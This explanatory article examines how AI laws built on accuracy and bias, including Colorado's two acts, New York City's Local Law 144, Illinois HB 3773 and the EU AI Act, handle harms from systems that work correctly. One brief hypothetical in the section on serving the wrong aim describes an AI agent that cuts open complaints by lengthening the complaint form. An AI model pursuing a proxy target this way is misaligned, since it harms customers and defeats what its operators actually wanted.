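# How AI laws built around fairness and accuracy handle harm from systems that work well

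## What does it mean for an AI system to cause harm by working well?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) were largely written for systems that sort people, such as software that matches faces, scores job applicants or estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. These systems make mistakes, often more about some groups than others, so many of the rules concern accuracy and bias. But a system can also cause harm without getting anything wrong. A camera network that correctly identifies everyone who walks past can frighten people away from a demonstration. A persuasive chatbot can talk its users into things they later regret, and a model that is good at finding software flaws is as useful to intruders as to the engineers who want to fix those flaws. How far rules about accuracy and bias can address such harms depends on what counts as getting something wrong, and the usual terms for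 that have several meanings.

### Accuracy, error rates and disparate impact

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that match the fact or label its makers want it to predict. Suppose police point a face recognition camera at 10,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a list of wanted people. The camera raises an alert for nine of the ten and for 20 people who are not on the list. It classifies 9,979 people correctly, so its accuracy is 99.79 percent. The 20 wrong alerts are false positives, about 0.2 percent of the people not on the list. The one wanted person it misses is a false negative, 10 percent of the people on it. The accuracy figure doesn't show either error rate. More than two-thirds of the camera's 29 alerts are wrong, and a camera that never raised an alert would have a higher accuracy of 99.9 percent.

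Which type of error does more harm depends on the task. *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Alice Xiang, 2022) describes how false negatives caused harm when Florida began using face recognition to check the identity of people applying for unemployment benefits. Applicants whose faces the software could not verify had to wait two to six hours for a video call. On a phone that unlocks by face, a false positive is worse because it lets a similar-looking relative in.

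Error rates can also differ between groups. The police camera might, for example, wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 white passers-by but 5 in 1,000 Black ones. Xiang, who leads AI ethics at Sony, calls such gaps "bias" and, in computer vision, traces them largely to training data (the example images a model learns from) with too few people from some groups.

A neutral rule or tool has a disparate impact when it burdens one protected group, such as one sex or race, more than another, whatever its user intended. This can happen even when nobody has made a mistake. US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The calculation doesn't consider whether any individual was a bad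 choice. In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, an employer chooses 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women. The men's selection rate is 40 percent, which is below the threshold of 48 percent, four-fifths of the women's 60 percent rate.

*Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, covered how disparate impact assessments might apply to selection tools that use AI. Federal support for the disparate impact approach has since weakened. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC was close to withdrawing its own decades-old guidelines and had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate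 Impact Guidance*.

### What people mean by "error"

A false alert is a wrong prediction, which these systems make as part of their normal operation. Face recognition software typically scores how alike two images are, and its operator chooses the score above which it reports a match. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more innocent ones. The camera may therefore flag the 20 strangers even when every component works as designed.

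A malfunction is a departure from the design. If a software update causes a screening tool to discard every résumé in a certain file format, the tool has broken, and someone can find the fault and fix it. Nobody can fix a false positive rate of 0.2 percent in that way, but engineers can train a better model, or the operator can accept more missed matches in exchange for fewer false ones.

A system that works well can still cause harm when people use it outside its intended purpose. In a brief supporting the defense in an Ohio case, *State v. Tolbert*, Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues argue that a detective presented a face match to a judge as a positive identification, although the disclaimers of Clearview, the company behind the software, describe its results as investigative leads only. That objection holds even if the match was correct. People can also put the whole system to a new use.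 According to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025), US immigration officers have used face recognition technology built for the border on protesters and activists in the street. This use could do harm even if every match were correct.

Laws and legal arguments often fail to distinguish these meanings, even though they call for different remedies. Improving a system's accuracy reduces wrong predictions, but it does little to prevent harm from a botched update and nothing to stop an officer from using a reliable system on people it was never meant for.

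### The zero-error test

The zero-error test is a thought experiment for sorting harms and has no legal force of its own. Suppose a system were always right and treated every group alike. A harm that would then disappear is an *error harm*, and one that would remain or grow is a *competence harm*. "Treated every group alike" has to mean the same rule and the same error rates for everyone. If it meant equal outcomes, disparate impact would vanish by definition and the test would be useless for hiring.

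Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, after face recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer, as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." This is an error harm, because software that was always right would not have matched Osorio, and police would have had no reason to jail him. It may involve two of the meanings of "error" at once, since Osorio alleges that department policy allowed face matches only as leads, and a detective who followed that policy might not have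 arrested him despite the wrong match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case is at an early stage.

Even if a camera above a protest correctly identifies every marcher, whatever their race or sex, the marchers may stay home next time or watch what they say. Xiang lists this kind of self-censorship among the harms of mass surveillance, along with the danger that a stalker learns where someone is. The self-censorship doesn't depend on the camera making mistakes, and accuracy probably makes it worse, since a camera that could identify only half the crowd would leave each marcher some hope of anonymity.

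Xiang's terms "mis-seen" and "seen" nearly fit these two cases. People are "mis-seen" when a system in use performs poorly on them by failing to detect their face, mistaking them for someone else or someone else for them, or putting a false label on what they are doing. Osorio was mis-seen in this sense. Xiang uses "seen" only for people whose images developers have collected and processed to build a system. She locates the harm of surveillance later, at deployment, when an operator compares a new face with a reference set of known people, such as a file of driver's license photos. A marcher whose picture no developer ever used is therefore "unseen" in Xiang's vocabulary, even though the system can identify her if her license photo is in the file. If we extend "seen" to include correct recognition by a working system, the term also fits the marcher.

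A hiring tool that rejects one group more often is harder to classify because it depends on what causes the gap. If the tool misreads one group's résumés, a perfect version would close the gap, so the harm is an error harm. But suppose that 60 of 100 applicants from group A would do the job well and only 30 of 100 from group B would, perhaps because group B had fewer chances to train for it. A tool that never errs would select those 60 and 30. Group B's selection rate would then be half of group A's, far below the four-fifths line, even though the tool made no mistakes. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, compares AI to a mirror. She argues that representative data keep the mirror from warping, but that even a perfect mirror reflects existing inequity.

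The same numbers illustrate a result she describes from fairness research. When groups have different base rates (here 60 and 30 percent), an imperfect model cannot both have equal error rates across groups and be well calibrated, meaning that its outputs mean the same thing for each group. Suppose the tool misses 20 percent of the good applicants and wrongly passes 10 percent of the others in both groups. From group A it selects 48 good applicants and 4 poor ones, so 92 percent of its picks are good. From group B it selects 24 good applicants and 7 poor ones, so only 77 percent are. The error rates are equal, but a recommendation is less reliable for applicants from group B. Perfect prediction would remove this conflict because every recommendation would be correct, but the gap between 60 and 30 percent would remain.

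A system that is "always right" has to be right about something in particular. Xiang gives the example of US drug arrests, where there is evidence that police have arrested Black people at higher rates despite similar rates of offending. A tool could predict arrests perfectly and still be badly wrong about who commits offenses. Likewise, a hiring tool might perfectly reproduce the ratings of past managers who were prejudiced. The resulting harm is a competence harm if the tool is judged against those ratings, but an error harm if it is judged against the work people actually did. Anyone applying the zero-error test therefore has to say which of these the tool is supposed to predict.

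### Serving the operator and serving the wrong aim

Much competence harm comes from a system that does what its operator wants but harms someone else, as the camera at the protest harms the marchers. In these cases, at least, an identifiable person or body wanted the result, and a law can address them.

An AI system can also cause harm by competently pursuing a goal that nobody wanted, which AI researchers call misalignment. Suppose a company sets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to reduce the number of open customer complaints. The agent correctly predicts that most people give up when a form asks for enough documents, so it lengthens the complaint form, and the number of complaints falls. Neither the company nor its customers wanted this, and more accurate predictions would make the agent better at deterring complaints. The company arguably made an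 error in setting the target, but the agent made no wrong prediction and did not malfunction, which is part of what makes misalignment hard to address in law.

Many systems harm people both when they make errors and when they work correctly. Police face recognition can lead to the wrong person being jailed, and it can also accurately track someone to a political meeting. Xiang points out that its lower reliability on people of color has not stopped police from using it to surveil them, so the same communities can be harmed by both its errors and its correct matches. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not." Some writers argue that making such a system fairer can increase the harm it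 does.

Accurate surveillance can even help correct a false match. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a face match despite his alibi. It counts more than a dozen such wrongful arrests in recent years. Dillon was later cleared. In the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), his lawyers allege that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the suspect's image and a search of a license plate database, which indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident. If they are right, the license plate data was evidence against the face match.

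A law that requires greater accuracy reduces only the harm caused by errors. Suppose a camera is used to identify all 10,000 people at a march. At 99 percent accuracy, it misnames 100 people and correctly names 9,900. If a new law requires 99.9 percent accuracy, the camera misnames 10 and correctly names 9,990. Ninety fewer people risk a visit from authorities looking for someone else, but ninety more lose their anonymity. Also requiring equal error rates would spread the ten remaining mistakes more evenly among the groups in the crowd, but it would not help the 9,990 people named correctly.

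Some privacy statutes do the reverse, Xiang notes, and treat collecting and processing a person's face data without informed consent as a harm in itself. Under these statutes, someone whom a system misidentifies or fails to recognize must show a further injury that already counts under the law, such as an unlawful arrest. Osorio had such an injury, but a person whose phone, office door and payment terminal all fail to recognize her on the same day may have no claim.

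## What counts as harm under AI laws built around bias and error?

AI laws rarely define harm itself. Most name an outcome that triggers a duty, such as a discriminatory decision or a serious incident. A system that works correctly falls under such a law only if it can cause that outcome. Colorado has passed two AI acts in two years, with different triggers for largely the same systems.

### Colorado's 2024 act

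The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The harm it addressed was algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected classification.

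The act required developers (those who built such systems or intentionally made substantial changes to them) and deployers (those who used them) to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer generally had to run a risk management program, assess each system at least once a year and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. The act presumed that companies meeting its requirements had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

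The definition does not require a mistake. The hiring tool described earlier never errs, yet it selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and only 30 of 100 from group B. If these are protected groups, the tool has an unequal impact, and the remaining question is whether that impact is "unlawful." The Colorado General Assembly seems to have left this to existing discrimination law, under which an employer can usually defend a practice by showing business necessity, for example that the practice predicts job performance. A tool that predicts performance perfectly gives the employer about as strong a defense as possible, although the applicants might still win by showing that an equally useful method would have less unequal impact.

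The act's duty of care covered only discrimination, even if other harms were foreseeable. Suppose a vendor upgrades a résumé screener to estimate the lowest salary each applicant would accept. The act required a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification, but a change qualified as substantial only if it created a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. If the low offers affected protected groups equally, the upgrade would not have qualified as a substantial modification.

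Some of the act's protections applied to any adverse decision, discriminatory or not. The deployer had to tell the person the principal reasons for the decision and give them a chance to correct wrong personal data and to appeal, with human review of the appeal if technically feasible.

None of this took effect. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the act was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, during a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14.

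### Colorado's replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the old act's duty of care and its definition of algorithmic discrimination. Its trigger is an "adverse outcome," such as a decision that denies someone a job, a loan or an apartment, or that materially reduces what the person gets. It doesn't matter whether the decision was correct. On paper, the new act therefore leaves more room to cover competence harm than the old one did. A materially lower salary offer can count as an adverse outcome. A developer must also tell deployers about any update likely to materially affect a system's outputs or performance, so the salary-estimating upgrade would probably require a notice.

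The act gives people more modest rights. A deployer must announce in advance that it uses automated decision-making technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask for a correction of inaccurate personal data and a human review.

Suppose a landlord's screening software predicts that an applicant will fall behind on the rent, so it recommends rejecting her. Colorado law lets her demand a correction if her file contains someone else's eviction. But if every fact in the file is right, she cannot make the landlord correct the prediction, even if it is wrong, because the Colorado General Assembly exempted "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from this remedy.

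Human review could help her in either case. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. Even if the prediction is right, the reviewer might accept her because her brother offers to guarantee the rent. But the act doesn't define what counts as a good reason to override a correct prediction, and the landlord has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." That probably gives companies more room to refuse than the 2024 act's test of technical feasibility. It is nearly always technically feasible for a person to look at a file, but a landlord with 500 applicants can argue that reviewing every rejection costs too much.

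The 2024 act already provided for human review on appeal, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as new in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The new act also no longer requires the deployer to state the principal reasons for a decision, a less noticed change. Someone whose data and score are both correct has nothing to fix, so the reasons may have been the most useful thing the old act offered her. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by January 1, 2027, and those rules may restore some of the detail.

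Discrimination also remains illegal, although the repeal removed a duty to look for it in advance. The Colorado General Assembly confirmed that developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and that using automated technology is no excuse. The act does not cover advertising, search or content moderation, and only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties. Levi and Ghaemmaghami put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first.

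### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 takes a statistical approach to hiring and promotion. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation:

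impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40 percent of the applicants from one group and 30 percent from another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women compared with Hispanic men.

A ratio of 0.75 is below the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, but the city's rule sets no minimum ratio. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes the figure can keep using the tool. In one example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, software scores applicants for "culture fit." Only 25 percent of the Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of the Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups have only 12 and 16 people, but the rule would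 not forbid the tool even if they were larger.

For tools that produce scores, the audit compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, both groups get a ratio of 1.0. This is true even if men have all ten of the highest scores and the employer plans to interview only the top ten.

The audit also doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. A program that advanced applicants by coin toss would score close to 1.0 in a large enough sample, while the perfect tool that picks 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would score 0.5. Local Law 144 is therefore a poor example of a law about error, though its audit can expose an accurate tool that burdens one group.

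Impact ratios cannot reveal a harm that falls evenly across race and sex. Suppose 1,000 people apply for warehouse jobs, and 20 percent of every group would join a union if hired. A tool correctly identifies and rejects those 200 people and advances everyone else. Each group has a selection rate of 80 percent, so every impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible result. This is a competence harm because 200 people are rejected for something they have a legal right to do, and a less accurate tool would have let some of them through.

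The law most likely to prohibit this is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which forbids employers to discriminate in hiring in order to discourage union membership. The Supreme Court held in *Phelps Dodge Corp. v. NLRB* (1941) that the Act protects job applicants as well as employees. A claim under the Act would depend largely on the employer's motive. An employer that asked the vendor to predict who would join a union would have great difficulty defending itself. But an employer could plausibly deny any hostility to unions if it had asked only for applicants who were unlikely to file grievances, and the software had learned that future union members file more of them. Local Law 144 might help indirectly, since it requires employers to tell candidates in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

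Even the audit duty is easy to avoid. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's definition, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight falls outside the law.

### Illinois

Illinois went further than New York City's Local Law 144, which only makes employers publish any discriminatory effect. House Bill 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act and took effect on January 1, 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal or similar decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. Employers must also notify workers that they are using AI for these decisions.

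As in Colorado's 2024 act, the harm is an effect on a protected group, whether or not the prediction is wrong. The bill also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The ban has no exception for proxies that predict well, so it would apply even if an employer found that zip codes improved its predictions because people who live near the workplace tend to stay longer. The bill probably wouldn't prohibit the union tool, since willingness to join a union is not a protected class under the Human Rights Act.

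### The EU's duties on data and accuracy

The strictest general duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. One is use in a listed area, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, whether or not the system makes mistakes. The other is through product safety law. As amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act treats part of a product as a safety component if it serves a safety function or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. Software that stops an elevator between floors in an emergency clearly qualifies. Software that makes a talking toy so charming that a child won't put it down probably doesn't qualify on this ground, because the danger comes from the software working well.

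Two of the duties on high-risk systems deal directly with bias and error. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets rules for the data that providers, the companies that develop these systems, use to train and test them. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take measures against those biases. Recital 67, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the data should be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose.

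The act is broader than the American laws in one respect, because it can cover a bias that affects any fundamental right, including the right to join a union. But it doesn't define "bias," and a provider could argue that a correct prediction of who will join a union isn't a bias.

Article 10 also requires providers to consider what their data are supposed to measure and represent. The provider of the policing tool that predicts drug arrests perfectly but gets drug offenses wrong would have to write down its assumptions. It would then at least have to consider whether arrests are a fair measure of crime, which accuracy scores don't test.

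The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not define an appropriate level with a figure, and it leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. The provider of the police camera described earlier could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.79 percent, even though more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. Declaring only that number would arguably breach the article, since the share of false alerts is surely a relevant metric.

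The same article requires systems to be robust against faults and secure against attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret both requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance. A camera that can still identify marchers in the rain, or while a hacker tries to confuse it, meets that standard better than one that can't, even though it is worse for the marchers.

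Article 15 does cover one harm that can accompany accurate predictions. Suppose a policing tool predicts many arrests in one neighborhood. The police send more patrols there and make more arrests, and the prediction comes true. If the tool then learns from those arrests, it will direct still more patrols there, and it may appear more accurate every month when measured against arrest records. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, the European Commission's text requires providers to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible where the outputs may be biased.

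Beyond these two articles, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and some deployers must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. The act also bans certain uses, and Article 82 allows authorities to act against a system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk.

### Serious incidents

The AI Act also has a duty to report harm after it happens. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines one as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that causes, even indirectly, at least one of four outcomes:

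- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "incident or" matter because, if only malfunctions counted, a provider would have nothing to report when a system did exactly what its designers intended. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the full phrase, "incident or malfunctioning," but law firms differ in how they summarize the draft. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a reportable incident as a malfunction that leads to harm. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* refers to an incident or malfunction, and includes harm from systems that people use for their intended purpose. A&O Shearman's version is closer to the statute,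 since "incident" would add nothing to "malfunctioning" if only malfunctions counted.

The difference would matter if a European employer used the union tool. EU data protection law tightly restricts the processing of data that reveal trade union membership, so the tool could well lead to a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an incident doesn't have to be a malfunction, the provider would have to report the breach, however accurate the tool's predictions were. Protesters who stay home because of a camera have a weaker case. Their decision is a serious effect, but it is hard to call it an incident, and it isn't one of the four outcomes unless the police broke some rule that protects fundamental rights.

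### The European delay

Most of these European duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for products. Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force in July 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance. Without an agreed way to measure accuracy, providers would find it hard to follow a duty to be "appropriately" accurate.

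Many systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. A private employer's hiring tool that is already on the market by December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The reporting duty in Article 73 kept its original start date of August 2, 2026, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the European Union postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. Providers therefore probably have little to report before December 2027.

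The amendment did not change the definition of a serious incident, but it made bias easier to correct. A new Article 4a lets more companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or religion, when this is strictly necessary to find and fix bias. Previously, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The permission now also covers deployers of those systems and those who make or use other AI systems, but the law does not require these groups to look for bias.

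### How the laws compare

The table applies each law to three rejected job applicants. The first was rejected because of a mistake. The other two were assessed by tools that make no mistakes, so their harms remain under the zero-error test.

| Law | Rejected because of wrong data or a wrong prediction | Rejected by an accurate tool that picks one protected group half as often | Rejected by an accurate tool that screens out future union members evenly |
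|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | Correction of data; appeal | Duty of care if the gap is unlawful; appeal | Appeal; duty of care doubtful |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Correction of data but not scores; human review | Human review; existing discrimination law | Human review |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Not measured | Published, not forbidden | Ratio of 1.0; advance notice only |
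| Illinois, HB 3773 | Forbidden if the effect is discriminatory | Possibly forbidden | Notice only |
| EU, Article 10 | Data quality duties | Examination for bias | Unclear |
| EU, Article 15 | Accuracy duty | No direct protection | No direct protection |
| EU, Article 3(49) | Report if one of the four outcomes follows | Report if it breaches rights obligations | Report if it breaches rights obligations |

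When these laws do cover accurate systems, they mostly rely on older law to decide what is wrong. Colorado's 2024 act covered only "unlawful" impacts, its successor points to existing discrimination statutes, and the European reporting duty depends on obligations elsewhere in EU law. This works reasonably well for the union tool, because legislators long ago barred employers from punishing people for joining a union. It works less well for new abilities, such as accurately estimating the lowest salary each applicant would accept. An employer may generally offer as little as wage and discrimination laws allow, so there may be no older rule against using such an estimate. Colorado's human review helps somewhat, but the reviewer works for the company that benefits from the low offer.

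Databases that sort AI laws and risks by subject are of limited use for measuring this gap. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an entry in a collection of AI laws maintained by Georgetown University researchers, lists the subjects of the act's requirements as accuracy, cybersecurity, evaluation, monitoring, transparency and registration. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which began in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 published frameworks, classifies risks by topic and by cause, including whether the cause was intentional. Neither scheme separates harms that better accuracy would prevent from those it would not. A count by subject would presumably group Local Law 144 under discrimination with laws that require providers to correct biased data, even though random selection would score better on its audit than a perfect predictor.

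## Can making a system fairer make it more harmful?

Some critics think that correcting a tool's unequal treatment of groups leaves the worst problems untouched, and a few think it can add to them. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, put both views to a US Senate subcommittee. His *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hartzog, 2023) lists bias mitigation as one of four "half-measures" in AI policy, along with transparency, ethical principles and individual choice. He calls bias mitigation indispensable, but he also argues that accurate systems are "if anything, more dangerous," because less-biased AI is more attractive to powerful people who might abuse it.

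### The half-measures argument

Hartzog's testimony makes a modest claim, that harm remains after a company removes bias from a system, and a bolder one, that removing the bias can increase the harm. In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), Hartzog, Richards and colleagues mainly defend the modest claim. They point out that people disagree about what fairness means, so companies allowed to choose their own definition will often choose a self-serving one. They also object that debating bias skips the earlier question of whether anyone should use the system for that purpose at all. For example, software that reads workers' faces for signs of boredom could work equally well on every face and still help a bullying manager.

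Some state laws on AI bias require little. California's Assembly Bill 302 of 2023 requires an inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems, including a description of the measures "in place, if any," against inaccurate or biased decisions. If an agency has taken no such measures, the inventory can record that. Under an Indiana law of 2024, state agencies similarly report whether anyone has evaluated their AI for bias. Hartzog and his co-authors would keep such rules, but they want legislators to add duties of loyalty and care, design rules and some bans.

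The testimony and the later essay offer less support for the bolder claim about accurate systems. Both cite a 2019 newspaper essay by Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger on reading facial expressions at work, but neither gives data on whether debiased systems do more damage.

### A monstrous system that passes its audit

The best-known illustration of the modest claim is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019). It describes a fictional company whose algorithm finds elderly people with few social connections. Drones collect them, and the company grinds them into food. The authors pose as researchers auditing the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, a widely used set of criteria for ethical AI.

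The first audit finds a serious bias. The algorithm selects 44.6 percent of white cisgender men but only 0.8 percent of Native American trans women. The company's engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of color. Afterward, the rates for all 30 groups lie between 41.2 and 56.9 percent. The rate is unchanged for white cisgender men and higher for each of the other 29 groups. The simple average across the groups rises from about 9 percent to about 50 percent.

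The other two criteria are just as easy to meet. The drone lists the variables behind the decision and gives the person ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects can speak to a human operator who can reverse the decision, and relatives have 30 days to appeal afterward. In outline, Colorado's AI acts provide the same protections: notice, an explanation and human review.

The satire's numbers are all invented, so they are not evidence of how often real audits go wrong. Its logical point is that a system can satisfy most fairness measures by treating everyone equally badly, because those measures compare groups with each other. Under the zero-error test, killing a correctly identified old person is a competence harm. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) updates the satire for language models. Its fictional company trains a model to match each community's values about whom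 to mulch, and counts it as a success when the model's choices come close to the community's preferred rates.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan applies similar reasoning to COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks what people would have thought if ProPublica had found no gap. Courts would still be using predictions to jail people for crimes they had not committed, and people have long debated whether that is ever just. He takes no side but complains that the argument about racial disparities has crowded out this debate.

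Narayanan gives several explanations for why fairness became the dominant concern. Computer scientists could turn it into clean mathematical problems, lawyers already had discrimination statutes to apply, and the public understood why unequal treatment was wrong. Companies also found it less threatening than demands for deeper reform. In hiring, he calls the result "a bandage for a bandage." Employers buy screening software instead of admitting they don't know how to choose good workers, and auditors then check the software for bias.

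Efforts to correct bias can themselves cause harm. In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), Balayn and Gürses warned that these efforts encourage companies to collect more data on minorities, who may already be vulnerable to surveillance. They mention a start-up that agreed with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of people's faces without their consent. The concern has become more pressing in Europe since the 2026 amendment to the AI Act let more companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, commissioned *Beyond Debiasing*, although it isn't an official EDRi position. In the foreword, EDRi's Sarah Chander writes that a focus on debiasing may promote the uptake of systems that fundamentally discriminate, which is close to Hartzog's bolder claim.

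### A model of total harm

A small model makes it easier to see when that could happen:

total harm = N × [e × c_e + (1 − e) × c_s]

Here N is the number of uses, e is the error rate, c_e is the harm per error and c_s is the harm per correct use. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose people use a tool 100,000 times, and each error does 100 units of harm while each correct use does 1 unit. At an error rate of 5 percent, the total harm is 100,000 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 595,000 units. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent lowers the total to 199,000. But if trust in the better tool raises use tenfold, the total becomes 1,990,000, more than three times what it was at the start. The improvement stops reducing total harm once use grows about threefold (595,000 ÷ 199,000 ≈ 2.99).

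Correcting bias can produce this kind of improvement. Suppose half the uses involve a group with an error rate of 1 percent and half a group with a rate of 9 percent, so the average is 5 percent. Lowering the second group's rate to 1 percent gives the cut described above. An engineer could also make the tool worse for the first group until both rates were 9 percent. The tool would then pass a test of equal error rates, but total harm would rise to 991,000.

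The result depends heavily on how much harm a correct use does:

| Harm per correct use | Total at 5% error | Total at 1% error | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 5-fold |
| 1 | 595,000 | 199,000 | 3-fold |
| 10 | 1,450,000 | 1,090,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | None; there is no gain |

The modest claim requires only that correct uses do some harm. If each does 1 unit, even a perfect tool causes 100,000 units of harm over 100,000 uses. The bolder claim can be true in two ways. First, a correct use may do more harm than an error, so greater accuracy increases harm even if use stays the same. This is plausible when a stalker searches for a woman's address, because a correct answer leads him to her door, while a wrong one wastes his time. Second, the improvement may increase use enough to outweigh the reduction in harm per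 use. This can happen even if correct uses are harmless, as in the first row, because a lower error rate can still produce more errors in total when use grows.

Whether the better version reduced harm depends on what caused the growth. If use would have grown tenfold anyway because the tool's price had fallen, the old version would have done 5,950,000 units of harm. The better version would then have prevented 3,960,000 of those units, even though total harm rose.

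The harm of a correct use is hard to measure. Narayanan describes one attempt, in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is a grave harm, and that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool could identify people who posed such a risk. For many tools, though, the harm per correct use is negative because correct uses help people. For example, a program that spots tumors does more good as more hospitals use it.

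### Do better tools spread further?

There is some indirect evidence that making systems fairer increases their use. Narayanan notes that vendors of hiring software advertise the bias audits their products have passed and offer customers "peace of mind." The vendors evidently believe that fairness sells, though this doesn't show how many extra sales it brings. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) found that, among people who use language models for emotional support, those who perceived more bias in the models trusted them less and saw fewer benefits in them. Removing bias might therefore encourage use, if users noticed the change. But people who trust a model more may not use it more, and they may think a model is fair when it is biased.

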